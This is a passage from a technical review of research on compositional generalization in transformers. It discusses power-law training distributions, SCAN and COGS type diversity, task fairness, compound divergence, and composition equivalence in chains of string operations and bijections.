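In several tasks, *The Power of Power Law* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that networks did better when the skills in their training data followed a power law than when they were sampled uniformly. If rare constituents were the bottleneck, uniform sampling should have been best. Under the power law, the probability of the $r$-th most common skill is proportional to $1/r^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the distribution more uneven. The tests always sampled the skills uniformly, so the networks trained on a power law were tested on a different distribution from the one they were trained on.

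In the arithmetic task, a transformer with 0.6 billion parameters had to evaluate expressions such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3 without writing any steps. The numbers ranged from 1 to 50, and each operation paired with a number counted as a skill. Under the power law with $\alpha = 1$, the most common number appeared 50 times as often as the rarest. Wang and colleagues assigned these frequencies to the numbers in shuffled order to avoid simply favoring small numbers. Averaged over four runs, accuracy was about 82% with the power law and 64% with uniform sampling. The entropy of the numbers was about 4.6 bits in the power-law training set and 5.6 bits in the uniform one.

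Nearly all the test expressions were new to the network, since there are about 25 billion possible expressions and training used about 10 million examples. But under both kinds of sampling, any test expression could have been drawn for training, so this is a weaker test than one that excludes particular combinations by design.

The contrast was sharper in a task that required a four-layer transformer to combine four permutations (reorderings) of five items into one. There are 120 such permutations. The network failed to learn the task in 200,000 training steps with uniform sampling, but learned it almost perfectly with $\alpha = 1.5$. It did so although the most common permutation made up about 41% of the draws and the rarest about one in 3,200. Power-law sampling also sped up learning in artificial school mathematics problems and in questions that chain several facts.

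Wang and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified task. Each of $d$ skills has a hidden value of +1 or −1, and the answer to an example is the product of the values of $k$ skills. The learner, which is not a transformer, multiplies its own estimates $w_i$ of the true values $w_i^*$. Early in training, the correction to skill $j$ has a size roughly proportional to

$$p_j\,|A|^{k-1}, \qquad A = \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i w_i w_i^*,$$

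where $p_i$ is the probability of skill $i$. The quantity $A$ measures how well the estimates agree with the true values, with more weight on common skills. The initial estimates are random, so under uniform sampling their agreements and disagreements nearly cancel. Under a power law, a few common skills dominate the sum and there is much less cancellation.

With 100 skills and four in each example, $A$ relative to the size of the initial estimates is typically about 0.10 under uniform sampling and 0.45 under a power law with $\alpha = 1.5$. Cubing these values gives 0.001 and 0.094. The rarest skill appears about a twenty-fourth as often under the power law as under uniform sampling, but its correction is still about four times as large. Once the learner has acquired the common skills, $A$ grows and the rare ones become easier to learn.

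The transformer that combined permutations followed a similar sequence, learning the common permutations first. After that, examples containing one rare permutation produced much larger training updates if the other three permutations were among the most common fifth.

For the simplified task, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient-based learning from uniform data needs on the order of $d^{k/2}$ examples, unless it uses a comparably large amount of computation. Under a power law with $\alpha > 1$ and an even, fixed $k$, about $d^{2\alpha}$ examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and the required precision. These bounds guarantee an advantage for the power law only if $k > 4\alpha$. The permutation experiment did not meet this condition, since it had $k = 4$ and $\alpha = 1.5$. The theorem therefore supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't directly predict the experiment's result.

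More unevenness is not always better. In the permutation task, exponents of 0.5 and 0.75 were too small for the network to learn, while 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5 worked. With 1.5, the network learned fastest at the start but made the slowest progress on rare permutations at the end. In these runs, frequency decreased in the permutations' numerical order, so the one that leaves everything in place was the most common. When the order was random, an exponent of 1.0 was no longer enough, so it also matters which skills are common.

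A power law does not always change how fast a transformer learns. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) reports on four-layer transformers that predicted the next token in an artificial language built from several levels of rules. Making the probabilities of the lowest-level rules uneven did not change how fast error fell once the training set was large, even when one rule had all the probability for each symbol.

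The apparent conflict between Wold and colleagues and Wang and colleagues may come from what their uneven training sets leave out. In Wold and colleagues' low-entropy sets, most verbs rarely or never appear in one of the clauses, so there is little evidence that verbs are interchangeable there. Under Wang and colleagues' power law, every skill can appear in every position and beside every other skill. Rare skills mostly appear with common ones, much like the less popular modules that caused no problem for Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons. Wang and colleagues' uniform data also contained the necessary combinations, but it gave the network too weak a signal to start learning from them. Neither group tested a power law with a constituent missing from one position, so it is unclear whether the faster start would help with a gap like the one for "jump".

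## How many interchangeable words and structures the training set contains

SCAN's "add jump" test gives a network only three verbs ("walk", "run" and "look") from which to learn that verbs are interchangeable. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with additional, invented verbs that follow the same rules. Swapping one of these verbs for another in both a command and its output always produces another correct pair, a property known as lexical symmetry. "Jump" still appeared only once, as a bare command, and the test stayed the same. The researchers removed some original commands as they added verbs, so the training set never exceeded its usual size of about 13,200 examples.

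Accuracy rose from near zero to almost 100% as the number of verbs grew. With many verbs, the transformer did well even with 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. It also handled several held-out verbs at once. With 100 verbs in ordinary use and ten that appeared only as bare commands, the best model scored 94.5%.

The vector for "jump" lay far from those of the other verbs in Lake and Baroni's network, but in Patel and colleagues' transformers it moved closer to them as the number of verbs in the training set increased. A further experiment suggests that a suitable vector is most of what a transformer needs to interpret "jump" correctly. The researchers first trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, and then on the original SCAN training set. The transformer was nearly perfect on "jump" if the second stage could change only the word vectors and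 the output layer, but did very poorly if it could change the whole network. Training on a few verbs can therefore undo what a network learned from many.

Part of the difficulty with "jump" comes from its output symbol. When Patel and colleagues changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK, the transformer was nearly perfect with the original three verbs, because WALK already appears in many composed outputs. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation for the high scores on "turn left".

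The new verbs also had to appear in enough commands. The transformer still generalized well when the number of examples per verb increased linearly or quadratically from the rarest verb to the most common. It struggled with a much steeper distribution, in which 10% of the verbs had 500 composed examples each, 30% had ten and 60% had one, so the most common 10% accounted for 93% of the composed examples. Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons had similar trouble with modules that appeared in about one combination. Moderate unevenness therefore does not prevent a transformer from filling a gap like the one for "jump", although these distributions are not the power laws that Wang and colleagues tested.

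### More words or more examples

Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, confirmed the effect with three-layer transformers. Accuracy on "add jump" rose from 3.5% to 77.4% when they doubled the data by adding new words, and to 99.7% with a twentyfold increase. They then separated the effect of the number of words from that of training set size, using SCAN's "around right" test and GeoQuery, a set of questions written by people.

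| Training set | SCAN "around right" | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 42.4% |
| Twofold increase | 73.0% | 45.9% |
| Words from the twentyfold increase, size of the twofold one | 96.1% | 43.6% |
| Full twentyfold increase | 99.4% | 47.9% |

With training set size held constant, more words gave a large gain on SCAN but no gain on GeoQuery, where each word then had fewer examples. The differences on GeoQuery are a few points, about as large as the spread between runs.

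Zhou and colleagues argue that a larger and more varied training set is harder to memorize, while the general rule stays as simple as before. To test this, they made memorization easier by first training a transformer on a fifth of the GeoQuery examples and gradually adding the rest. Accuracy fell from 42.4% to 24.8%, although the number of training steps was the same and the transformer was eventually trained on the whole dataset. When the first stage contained only a fifth of the basic words, accuracy fell to 1.7%.

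Unlike variety across the dataset, variety within a single example lowered accuracy. In an enlarged version of SCAN, limiting commands to a length of 62 instead of 500 raised accuracy on "jump" from 16.7% to 47.3%, probably because each word's contribution is easier to work out in a short command.

### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues extend the idea from words to structures. Grammars sort expressions into types, such as verbs and noun phrases. A constructor is a word or rule that builds an expression of one type. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one constructor, which joins an article to a noun. "A cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" come from another, which adds a prepositional phrase. Type diversity is the number of different constructors of one type in the training set. Replacing "a cat on a mat" with "a cup on a table" leaves the type diversity of noun phrases unchanged, while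 adding "a lazy cat" raises it.

In COGS, type diversity is much higher for words than for structures. The number of constructors per lexical type ranges from 20, for verbs such as "say" that introduce a clause, to about 400, for nouns. Noun phrases have only three constructors: simple nouns with an article, proper names, and nouns with a prepositional phrase. Moisio and colleagues attribute transformers' failures on the structural tests to this small variety of structures.

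They tested the idea on one structural gap, in which nouns with prepositional phrases occur only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. Each row of the table includes the additions from all the rows above it. The accuracies are means over 12 random starting points, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Addition to the training set | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only more sentences of the original kinds | a cat on a mat (as object) | 1.7% (±1.7) |
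| Participial phrases in subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2% (±4.3) |
| Participial phrases in objects | a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% (±8.5) |
| Adjectives | a small mouse | 26.0% (±13.7) |
| Relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4% (±18.2) |
| Plural nouns | big dogs | 69.3% (±12.7) |
| Seven more verb tenses | will walk | 73.3% (±10.2) |
| Two artificial noun-phrase structures | the dog a2 a deck | 92.4% (±1.9) |

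The first row is a control for dataset size. The additions increased the training set from about 1.7 million to 2.7 million tokens, so Moisio and colleagues enlarged the original training set by the same amount, using familiar structures with different words. Accuracy barely changed, going from 2.1% to 1.7%.

The verb tenses are a second control. They add variety to the training set but not to its noun phrases, so the hypothesis predicts little benefit. The mean rose by four points, which is not a clear gain because it is less than half the standard deviation. Scores in the middle rows vary so much that two networks trained on the same data could perform very differently. Only the most diverse training set gave consistently high scores.

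The table does not show how much each structure contributes, because every row builds on the previous ones. The structures' resemblance to the tested one may matter as well as their number. The artificial structure "the dog a2 a deck" has the same layout as "the dog on a deck", with a noun, a linking word and a second noun phrase. Its logical form also has the same layout as that of a prepositional phrase, with a different label. Some of the last 19 points could therefore come from having two structures in the training set that closely resemble the tested one.

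Type diversity also depends on how a grammar divides up the language. Moisio and colleagues use Grammatical Framework, a system for writing grammars as programs. It attaches "on a mat" to "cat" before adding the article, so the prepositional phrase is, strictly speaking, part of a constructor for common nouns. The researchers still count it toward noun phrases because common nouns never occur outside noun phrases in their data.

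### Three levels of structure in SCAN

Moisio and colleagues compared words and structures more directly, using modified versions of SCAN with three levels. Verbs form verb phrases, and a new kind of command combines three verb phrases in a particular order. At each level, one constructor appears in training only in its simplest use.

| Level | Training example of the held-out constructor | Constructors added |
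|---|---|---|
| Verb | `jump` → `JUMP` | 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Verb phrase | `walk opposite right` → `RTURN RTURN WALK` | 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Three-phrase command | `vp2vp3vp1 walk look run` → `LOOK AND RUN AND WALK` | 0, 4, 8 or 16 |

The additions are nonsense words with consistent meanings. For example, "avaa" puts the direction first, then the verb, then the direction twice, so "walk avaa left" becomes LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. Combining every option gave 120 training sets, and the researchers trained 14 small transformers on each. All the training sets had between 440,000 and 468,000 tokens, except the one with no additions, which was smaller.

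At all three levels, accuracy rose from about 0–3% with few constructors of the tested type to about 60–90% with many. The two structural levels followed much the same pattern as the verbs, so Moisio and colleagues conclude that structural generalization is not inherently harder for transformers. However, each SCAN structure has its own signal word, such as "opposite" or "avaa", which weakens the comparison because learning a new structure is then partly like learning a new word. In COGS, by contrast, prepositional phrases can begin with any of three prepositions.

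Adding constructors of other types improved accuracy when the training set had few constructors of the tested type, but reduced it when there were many. With ten added verbs and no added three-phrase commands, raising the number of added verb-phrase constructors from 0 to 90 increased accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 added verbs, the same change reduced accuracy from 93% to 76%. The researchers attribute the loss to the fixed size of the training set, since more constructors of one type leave fewer examples for each of the others. Three-phrase commands showed a similar reversal. Accuracy on the held-out verb phrase, however, depended only on the number of verb-phrase constructors, and stopped improving after about 60 had been added.

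### A broader test of structure

The gains were smaller on SLOG, an extension of COGS that focuses on structural generalization and includes questions and relative clauses. Moisio and colleagues added participial phrases, adjectives, plurals and verb tenses, and changed the notation. Average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%. Both averages exclude three tests of deeper nesting and a test of simple questions that transformers already pass.

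The effect varied widely between tests. With more diverse noun phrases, accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 35% on prepositional phrases in subjects and to about 80% on one kind of nested clause, but only from 0% to 1.8% on relative clauses in subjects. The added tenses helped with questions about something inside a second clause, such as "What did Emma say that the cat found?", but not with another test of clauses.

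Moisio and colleagues credit most of the average gain to noun phrases, but the notation had large effects in some tests. The logical form of a question such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" should contain one question mark, which marks the unknown recipient. Transformers wrote more than one in 63.2% of cases when the output followed the order of the sentence, and in 18.1% when the output named the jacket before assigning the roles.

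### Whether the output format explains the COGS failures

According to *ReCOGS*, numbering by word position is one of the incidental details that lower transformers' scores on COGS. If prepositional phrases occur only in objects in the training set, their terms always contain fairly high numbers and never come first among the assertions in the output. A transformer can learn these regularities, which then make it less likely to give the right answer when the phrase is in the subject. The test required the prepositional phrase's term to come first, but in the error analysis, none of the transformer's outputs put it there.

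The researchers weakened these regularities without adding prepositional phrases to ordinary subjects. Moving some objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", raised accuracy from 0% to 18.6%. Adding filler words such as "um", which shift the position numbers, brought it to 20.5%.

A third change in *ReCOGS* added participial phrases, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", to both subjects and objects, which raised accuracy to 24.7%. The proposed reason was again that the new phrases expose the network to a wider range of positions. If so, participial phrases in subjects alone should be enough, because the test puts the prepositional phrases in subjects. Moisio and colleagues tested this by removing the participial phrases from objects.

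| Participial phrases in training | With their own label in the output | With the same label as prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|
| In subjects and objects | 32.0% (±17.6) | 83.8% (±1.5) |
| Only in subjects | 0.2% (±0.4) | 81.8% (±4.0) |

The gain almost disappeared with separate labels, so exposure to new positions cannot explain it. With a shared label, "painting" works like a new preposition. The training set then contains examples of such phrases in subjects, and the network only has to extend the pattern to "in", "on" and "beside".

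The left column also shows a limit of counting constructors. Both training sets contain the same noun-phrase structures and so have the same type diversity, yet one gave 32.0% and the other 0.2%. When participial phrases occur only in subjects and prepositional phrases only in objects, the data fit a grammar in which each position has its own kind of phrase. Participial phrases in both positions provide evidence that subjects and objects draw on the same set. A new structure therefore seems to help most when it appears in the same positions as structures the network already knows.

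Notation still matters. The gains from moving objects and adding filler words remain, and in Moisio and colleagues' revised format, participial phrases in subjects alone raised accuracy from 1.7% to 6.2%. The two COGS tests of deeper nesting support *ReCOGS* more strongly. Their longer outputs contain position numbers that never occur in training. *ReCOGS* joined existing training examples to cover these lengths and numbers without adding deeper nesting, and accuracy rose above the best published results. Moisio and colleagues left these two tests out of their COGS experiments because the unseen numbers make them practically impossible.

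### Whether the training data license the answer

Another objection is that the COGS training data do not determine the right answer. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) defines fairness using a simple learner that breaks each example into a tree of operations and stores the output of each operation for every input it receives in training. A training set is fair if this learner can then solve the whole task, which is guaranteed if the set includes every operation with every input that operation can receive.

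Their small example uses eight logical formulas of the form $p \Rightarrow u(q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are true (T) or false (F). The operator $u$ is either negation ($\neg$) or $\varepsilon$, which leaves a value unchanged. Four formulas are enough:

| Training formula | Input to $u$ | Inputs to $\Rightarrow$ |
|---|---|---|
| $T \Rightarrow \varepsilon F$ | F | T, F |
| $T \Rightarrow \neg F$ | F | T, T |
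| $F \Rightarrow \neg T$ | T | F, F |
| $F \Rightarrow \varepsilon T$ | T | F, T |

The table covers both inputs for each version of $u$ and all four inputs for $\Rightarrow$. The learner can therefore evaluate the unseen formula $T \Rightarrow \neg T$ by looking up $\neg T = F$ and then $T \Rightarrow F = F$, even though the F in $T \Rightarrow F$ came from a different expression in training.

COGS meets this standard for "hedgehog" as an object, because all simple nouns have the same kind of logical form. It does not meet it for "the cake on the plate" as a subject, because in training the operation that joins a subject to a verb phrase never receives that kind of logical form. *ReCOGS* concedes that a learner could reasonably conclude from COGS that prepositional phrases belong only in objects, since natural languages often treat subjects and objects differently. According to Moisio and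 colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) go further and call the test ill-posed, partly because pretrained language models, which were trained on such subjects elsewhere, have no trouble with it.

Moisio and colleagues reply that this evidence shows only that the structural test is harder than the lexical ones. They also point out that Geiger and colleagues define a property sufficient for fairness but then describe it as a minimal requirement. A training set could lack that property and still give a learner good reason to prefer the general rule. People can understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never seen, so Moisio and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect the same of a transformer.

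The COGS results support a middle position. The original training data left open whether a subject can contain a prepositional phrase, which is the basis of the fairness objection, but greater type diversity can make the intended answer more likely without including examples of it. Even the most diverse training set never puts a prepositional phrase in a subject, so a grammar that forbids it still fits the data, and the test is as unfair by the strict standard as before. Yet accuracy reached 92.4%. An exception for prepositional phrases is less plausible when nearly every other kind of noun phrase occurs in both subject and object positions, and the transformer's behavior changed accordingly.

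Fair data do not guarantee success either. Geiger and colleagues built provably fair tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and standard networks failed to generalize as required. Only networks designed for the task did well, though not perfectly. The standard networks were recurrent and tree-structured, so these results do not directly concern transformers.

### Why accuracy can rise or fall with divergence

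The findings on type diversity seem to conflict with a widely used measure of how hard a compositional test is. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) use "atoms" for the basic parts of an example and "compounds" for the ways those parts combine. In their datasets, the atoms are the rules that generate each example. For instance, if training includes "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test question "Who produced Inception?" combines familiar atoms into a new compound.

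They measure how much the training and test sets differ in each respect. If $p_k$ is the share of item $k$ in training and $q_k$ its share in the test, the atom divergence and compound divergence are

$$D_A = 1 - \sum_{k \in \text{atoms}} p_k^{0.5}\, q_k^{0.5}, \qquad D_C = 1 - \sum_{k \in \text{compounds}} p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}.$$

Both are 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Because the exponent on $p_k$ in the second formula is small, the result depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. For example, a compound that makes up half of the test set but only 1% of training contributes 68% as much to the sum as it would if it also made up half of training. With the exponents for atoms, it would contribute only 14% as much.

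Keysers and colleagues split a fixed pool of examples into training and test sets, choosing examples one at a time to reach a target compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. On their dataset of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, a transformer scored 98.5% with a random split and 17.9% at the maximum compound divergence of about 0.7. On SCAN, its accuracy fell from 100% to 1.1%. Across splits of the question dataset, compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variance in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11–22%.

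In Moisio and colleagues' SCAN experiments, accuracy instead rose with compound divergence, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 at the three levels. It also rose with atom divergence. This happens because the test set stays the same while the training set gains constructors that the test never uses. Suppose that training and test use the same four verbs equally often, so that the atom divergence, counting only verbs, is zero. Adding 90 equally common verbs to training reduces the original four to 4/94 of the total, and the divergence rises to $1 - \sqrt{4/94} \approx 0.79$. The test is no harder, and the network has 90 more examples of how verbs behave.

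Higher divergence in Keysers and colleagues' experiments mostly meant that the training set lacked more of the combinations in the test, whereas in Moisio and colleagues' experiments it meant that the training set contained more material that the test did not require. Both situations can produce the same $D_C$, so $D_C$ alone does not indicate how difficult a test is. The opposite correlations are less contradictory than they seem, because Keysers and colleagues' method deliberately keeps atom divergence close to zero, and adding many new verbs breaks that condition. The results still conflict with Keysers and colleagues' broader suggestion that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of compositional generalization.

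## Order, position and duplicate functions in chains of operations

The order of operations in a chain can change the result. Keeping only the vowels in "orange" and then shifting each letter forward by one gives "pbf", but the reverse order gives "o". In experiments on such chains, the input has one token per operation, in the order they are applied, followed by the string.

### Which chains appear in training

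Ramesh and colleagues trained 12-layer decoder-only transformers on strings of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Most of their modules were bijections, which replace each symbol using a fixed one-to-one table. Chains had five positions, and each position had its own four bijections plus the identity, which leaves the string unchanged. This gives $5^5$ = 3,125 chains with every module in its usual position.

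A step-by-step model, which writes out the intermediate strings, needed only about 30 to 100 of these chains in training to handle nearly all 3,125. But the choice of chains mattered. Training on each bijection alone, with the identity in the other four positions, did not produce broad generalization, even though that training set has compositional support and also connected support, since the shared identity tokens link its chains. When all training chains had the same number of modules other than the identity, the model generalized to most chains only if that number was at least three.

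Generalizing to modules in unfamiliar positions was much harder. If each of the five positions can hold any of the 20 bijections or the identity, there are $21^5$ = 4,084,101 chains. Models trained with modules only in their usual positions failed when the modules moved, and adding 100 rearranged chains to the training set brought partial success. No training set the researchers tried was enough for models to generalize to all four million chains. In Hadley's terms, the models were weakly systematic at best, since they needed training examples with modules in the positions used in the test.

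*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) reports another failure with mixed chains. A transformer was trained on many small tasks, each with its own rules, which it had to infer from examples in the input. It correctly answered every query that applied a reversing function $f$ three times. But when $f$ came before a second function $g$ in the hidden list of rules, it answered no $fgf$ queries correctly. About 80% of its outputs for these queries were the right answer to $fff$. Length does not explain the difference, since both kinds of query are equally long.

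### Chains without written steps

Direct models did far worse on bijections. Ramesh and colleagues trained one on 2,000 of the 3,125 chains, and it still failed on the others. Even with chains of only two bijections and 25 choices for each, a direct model trained on 500 of the 625 pairs failed on the remaining 125.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the cause is how a transformer orders its computation. A direct model has to apply all the modules during one pass through its layers. If it stores module $F$ in an early layer and module $G$ in a later one, it can compute $F$ then $G$, but not $G$ then $F$. To handle both orders, it needs copies of the modules in several layers, and each copy needs its own training examples. They proved that a transformer with one layer per module can do this with suitable weights, but training did not find them. In their simplified calculation, a direct model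 needs more training chains than a model that writes out its steps, by a factor proportional to the chain's length. For five modules, that factor would not explain why 2,000 chains were too few for a direct model when 100 were enough with written steps.

Direct chains did work when they combined one of 25 bijections with one of 25 permutations. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, the model could handle all of them. A bijection changes the symbols and a permutation changes their positions. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that the direct computation is possible because these two changes are independent.

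Writing out intermediate steps also greatly improved accuracy in pretrained language models. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers kept each model's weights fixed and added skills, such as shifting a string of digits or swapping neighboring digits, as short blocks of learned input vectors. Mean accuracy was at most 7.6% when the model had to apply two separately learned skills at once, but between 88.2% and 100% when it wrote the result of the first skill and then received that result as input for the second.

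The new skills had never appeared together in training. The digit skills did combine with older operations they had been trained alongside, with a median accuracy of 100%. Success could also depend on which learned version of an operation a skill was trained with. The researchers retrained skills alongside particular learned blocks, then replaced those blocks with separately learned versions of the same operations. Median accuracy fell from 98.0% to 12.7% in one model and from 95.3% to 0.5% in another, although every replacement worked well alone.

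### Different chains that compute the same function

A new chain does not always require a new computation. In a variant of their experiment, Ramesh and colleagues used the same four bijections in every position. The 3,125 chains then computed only 1,365 different functions, because moving the identity to another position changes the chain but not its result. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Two chains $F$ and $F'$ are equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

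$$F(x) = F'(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in S.$$

Unlike the exchange of input fragments in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), this relation concerns entire chains of modules.

Chains can also be equivalent on some inputs and not others. In the example below, "sort" puts letters in alphabetical order, and "mode" returns the most frequent letter, breaking ties alphabetically.

| Input | Filter, then mode, then sort | Mode, then sort, then filter |
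|---|---|---|
| orange | oae → a → a | a → a → a |
| combed | oe → e → e | b → b → nothing |

The two chains agree whenever the mode of the original string is a vowel. A direct model that has learned the first chain can therefore get "orange" right on the second by treating that chain as the first, without applying the modules in a new order.

To measure how much direct models depend on equivalences between chains, Pruthi and colleagues compared two sets of six modules. The first set consisted of random bijections on the 26 letters. They tested the chains on 1,000 random strings and found no two that computed the same function. The second set contained the string operations filter, sort, mode, shift, union and concatenate, which produce many exact and partial equivalences. For example, shift and sort can swap places unless the string contains a "z", which shift turns into an "a". About 77%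 of random strings of six different letters contain no "z".

On the bijections, direct models learned the training chains perfectly but scored 0% on unseen ones at every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Chains of six modules have 720 possible orders, and training direct models on 576 of them did not help with the other 144.

Direct models also became nearly perfect when the researchers padded the same chains with identity modules. A chain of six bijections and one identity has seven equivalent versions, one for each position of the identity. If 80% of all chains are randomly assigned to training, the chance that all seven versions of a given chain end up in the test set is $0.2^7$, or about one in 78,000. Almost every test chain therefore had an equivalent in training.

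With the string operations, Pruthi and colleagues varied the amount of equivalence directly. They sorted the 720 orders into 14 classes of equivalent chains and swapped chains between the training and test sets, which kept the test set the same size.

| Test chains with an equivalent in training | Direct model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
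| 100% | 78.2% |

Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model, showed the same trend. But having an equivalent chain in training did not guarantee success. Accuracy at the halfway point was 10%, while it would have been about 39% if every test chain with an equivalent had a 78% chance of success. Some equivalences hold for only some inputs, and some classes are small. In the padded bijection task, a model had to be trained on four or five of the seven versions of a chain before it could handle the rest.

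### How similar is equivalent?

These results depend on how much two chains must agree to count as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues put two chains in the same class if their outputs matched on at least 1% of test strings, or if a series of such matches linked them. This threshold is very low, so they then repeated the comparison with stricter ones.

| Agreement required | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
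|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The first row uses the same threshold as the previous table, but its accuracies differ somewhat. The rise in the middle column shows why the threshold matters. With a 95% threshold, two chains that agree on 90% of strings count as unrelated, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. The direct model can then score well on supposedly new functions by reproducing similar functions from training.

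A low threshold also has a disadvantage, because it can separate chains by their modules' positions as well as by their overall function. Pruthi and colleagues describe one class of 24 chains that end with union followed by concatenate. The other four modules can be ordered in exactly 24 ways, so the class appears to contain every chain with that ending. Keeping the whole class out of training would also remove the ending, so part of the failure on unshared classes could come from unfamiliar positions. The bijection results do not have this problem, since the researchers split those chains at random and accuracy was still zero.

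### When the answer is right and the steps are wrong

Step-by-step models can also exploit equivalences. On the string operations, Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models gave correct final answers more often than correct intermediate results. On the bijections without equivalences, the two accuracies were identical.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to apply two operations to a string of letters. One operation moved every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other rotated the string by one position. The order of these operations does not affect the result. Transformers trained on one order and tested on the other got 100% of the final answers right but 0% of the written steps, because they wrote the steps in the order used in training.

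The same experiments also show that written steps can fail when training contains very few chains. Two operations can form four chains of length two if an operation can be repeated. After training on three of these, the models answered only 0.01% of examples from the fourth correctly. Fine-tuning quickly corrected this when about 0.015% of the examples came from the unseen chain. Ramesh and colleagues' models succeeded after training on a much smaller share of the possible chains, but that share included dozens of chains.

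### Measuring changes in position and context

A training set may contain every module in every position and still show some modules there very rarely. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For chains of length $k$, the position-wise coverage shift is

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_i P^{\text{test}}_j(i)\,\ln\frac{P^{\text{test}}_j(i)}{P^{\text{train}}_j(i)},$$

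where $P_j(i)$ is the share of chains that have module $i$ in position $j$. The pair-wise shift $D_{\text{pair}}$ applies the same formula to neighboring pairs of modules, pooled over all positions.

Suppose that two modules can fill a position, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in training and 0.5 each in the test. The contribution of that position, before averaging, is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

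A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. Swapping the training and test shares gives only 0.37 nats, because the divergence gives more weight to modules that are rare in training but common in the test. The divergence is infinite if a module in the test never occupied that position in training. Connected support is a yes-or-no condition that does not depend on how often each module appears.

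Pruthi and colleagues started by sampling the modules equally in each position, then increasingly favored half of them in training and the other half in the test. At the strongest setting, the favored modules had 220 times the sampling weight of the others. The accuracy of both direct and step-by-step models fell steadily as the difference between the training and test distributions grew. It fell faster on the string operations, where equivalences offered shortcuts that depended on familiar positions.

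Stronger bias also reduced the variety of chains, and at the strongest setting, sets of 360 contained only 50 different ones. The researchers therefore trained comparison models on equally few different chains with no coverage shift. For the string operations, the reduced variety explained part of the performance loss, but the shift still had a clear effect. For the bijections, the shift caused nearly all of the loss.

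Changing which modules appeared side by side had a weaker effect on the bijections. Models performed well unless some pairs never appeared in training. On the string operations, accuracy declined as the pair-wise shift increased, even when every pair still appeared in training.

Step-by-step models with absolute position encodings were more sensitive to position-wise shifts than those with relative encodings, especially on the bijections. Direct models with absolute encodings also had trouble using equivalences from the padded task. Their accuracy stopped improving once about half of the classes were shared, and most of their errors were on chains that began with the identity. However, Wold and colleagues found that absolute encodings handled uneven verb frequencies better, so neither type is best for every gap in the data.

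Coverage shifts may also explain why models do poorly on new chain lengths. Pruthi and colleagues trained models on one length and tested them on others, filling empty positions with the identity. Step-by-step models did well only near the training length. Changing the number of identity modules changes how often each module appears in each position, and the measured shifts were larger for lengths further from the training length.

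### A test with real programs

Pruthi and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, on predicting the output of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The benchmark includes several programs for the same problem, which reach the same result by different steps and so are a natural example of composition equivalence.

The researchers selected nine problems with six equivalent programs each. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples, adding four of the six programs for none, five or all nine of the problems. Accuracy rose substantially as they added more equivalent programs, and replacing the function names with random strings did not remove the effect. When the fine-tuning data contained no equivalent programs, the model improved only slightly on all but a few of the selected problems. It improved more on those few, perhaps because similar functions appeared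 under other names.

This agrees with the results from small transformers but is weaker evidence for the cause. The programs differed in length, structure and libraries, which the researchers could not control. They also could not inspect the pre-training data, so they assumed it had not taught the model to predict program outputs. They do not claim that equivalence was the only reason for the gains. Seeing four solutions also gives a model practice with a problem's typical inputs and outputs, which might help it with another solution.

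### Hiding the intermediate states

In the bijection experiments, each module was a small table that could appear in full in the training data. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) studied modules that the training data cover only partly. Their artificial worlds have about 1,000 states, and each action leads from any state to a fixed next state. In one world, action $R$ always reverses action $L$. The training data omit 10% of one action's moves, but the remaining data and this rule determine them. If $L$ leads from state $t$ to state $s$, then $R$ must lead from $s$ to $t$.

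Each network trained on the same two-action paths in one of two formats. In next-state training, the input included the state after the first action. In what Detkov and Thomson call compositional training, the input gave only the starting state and the actions, but the network still had to predict the state after the first action. In both cases, the test was to predict the result of a single action.

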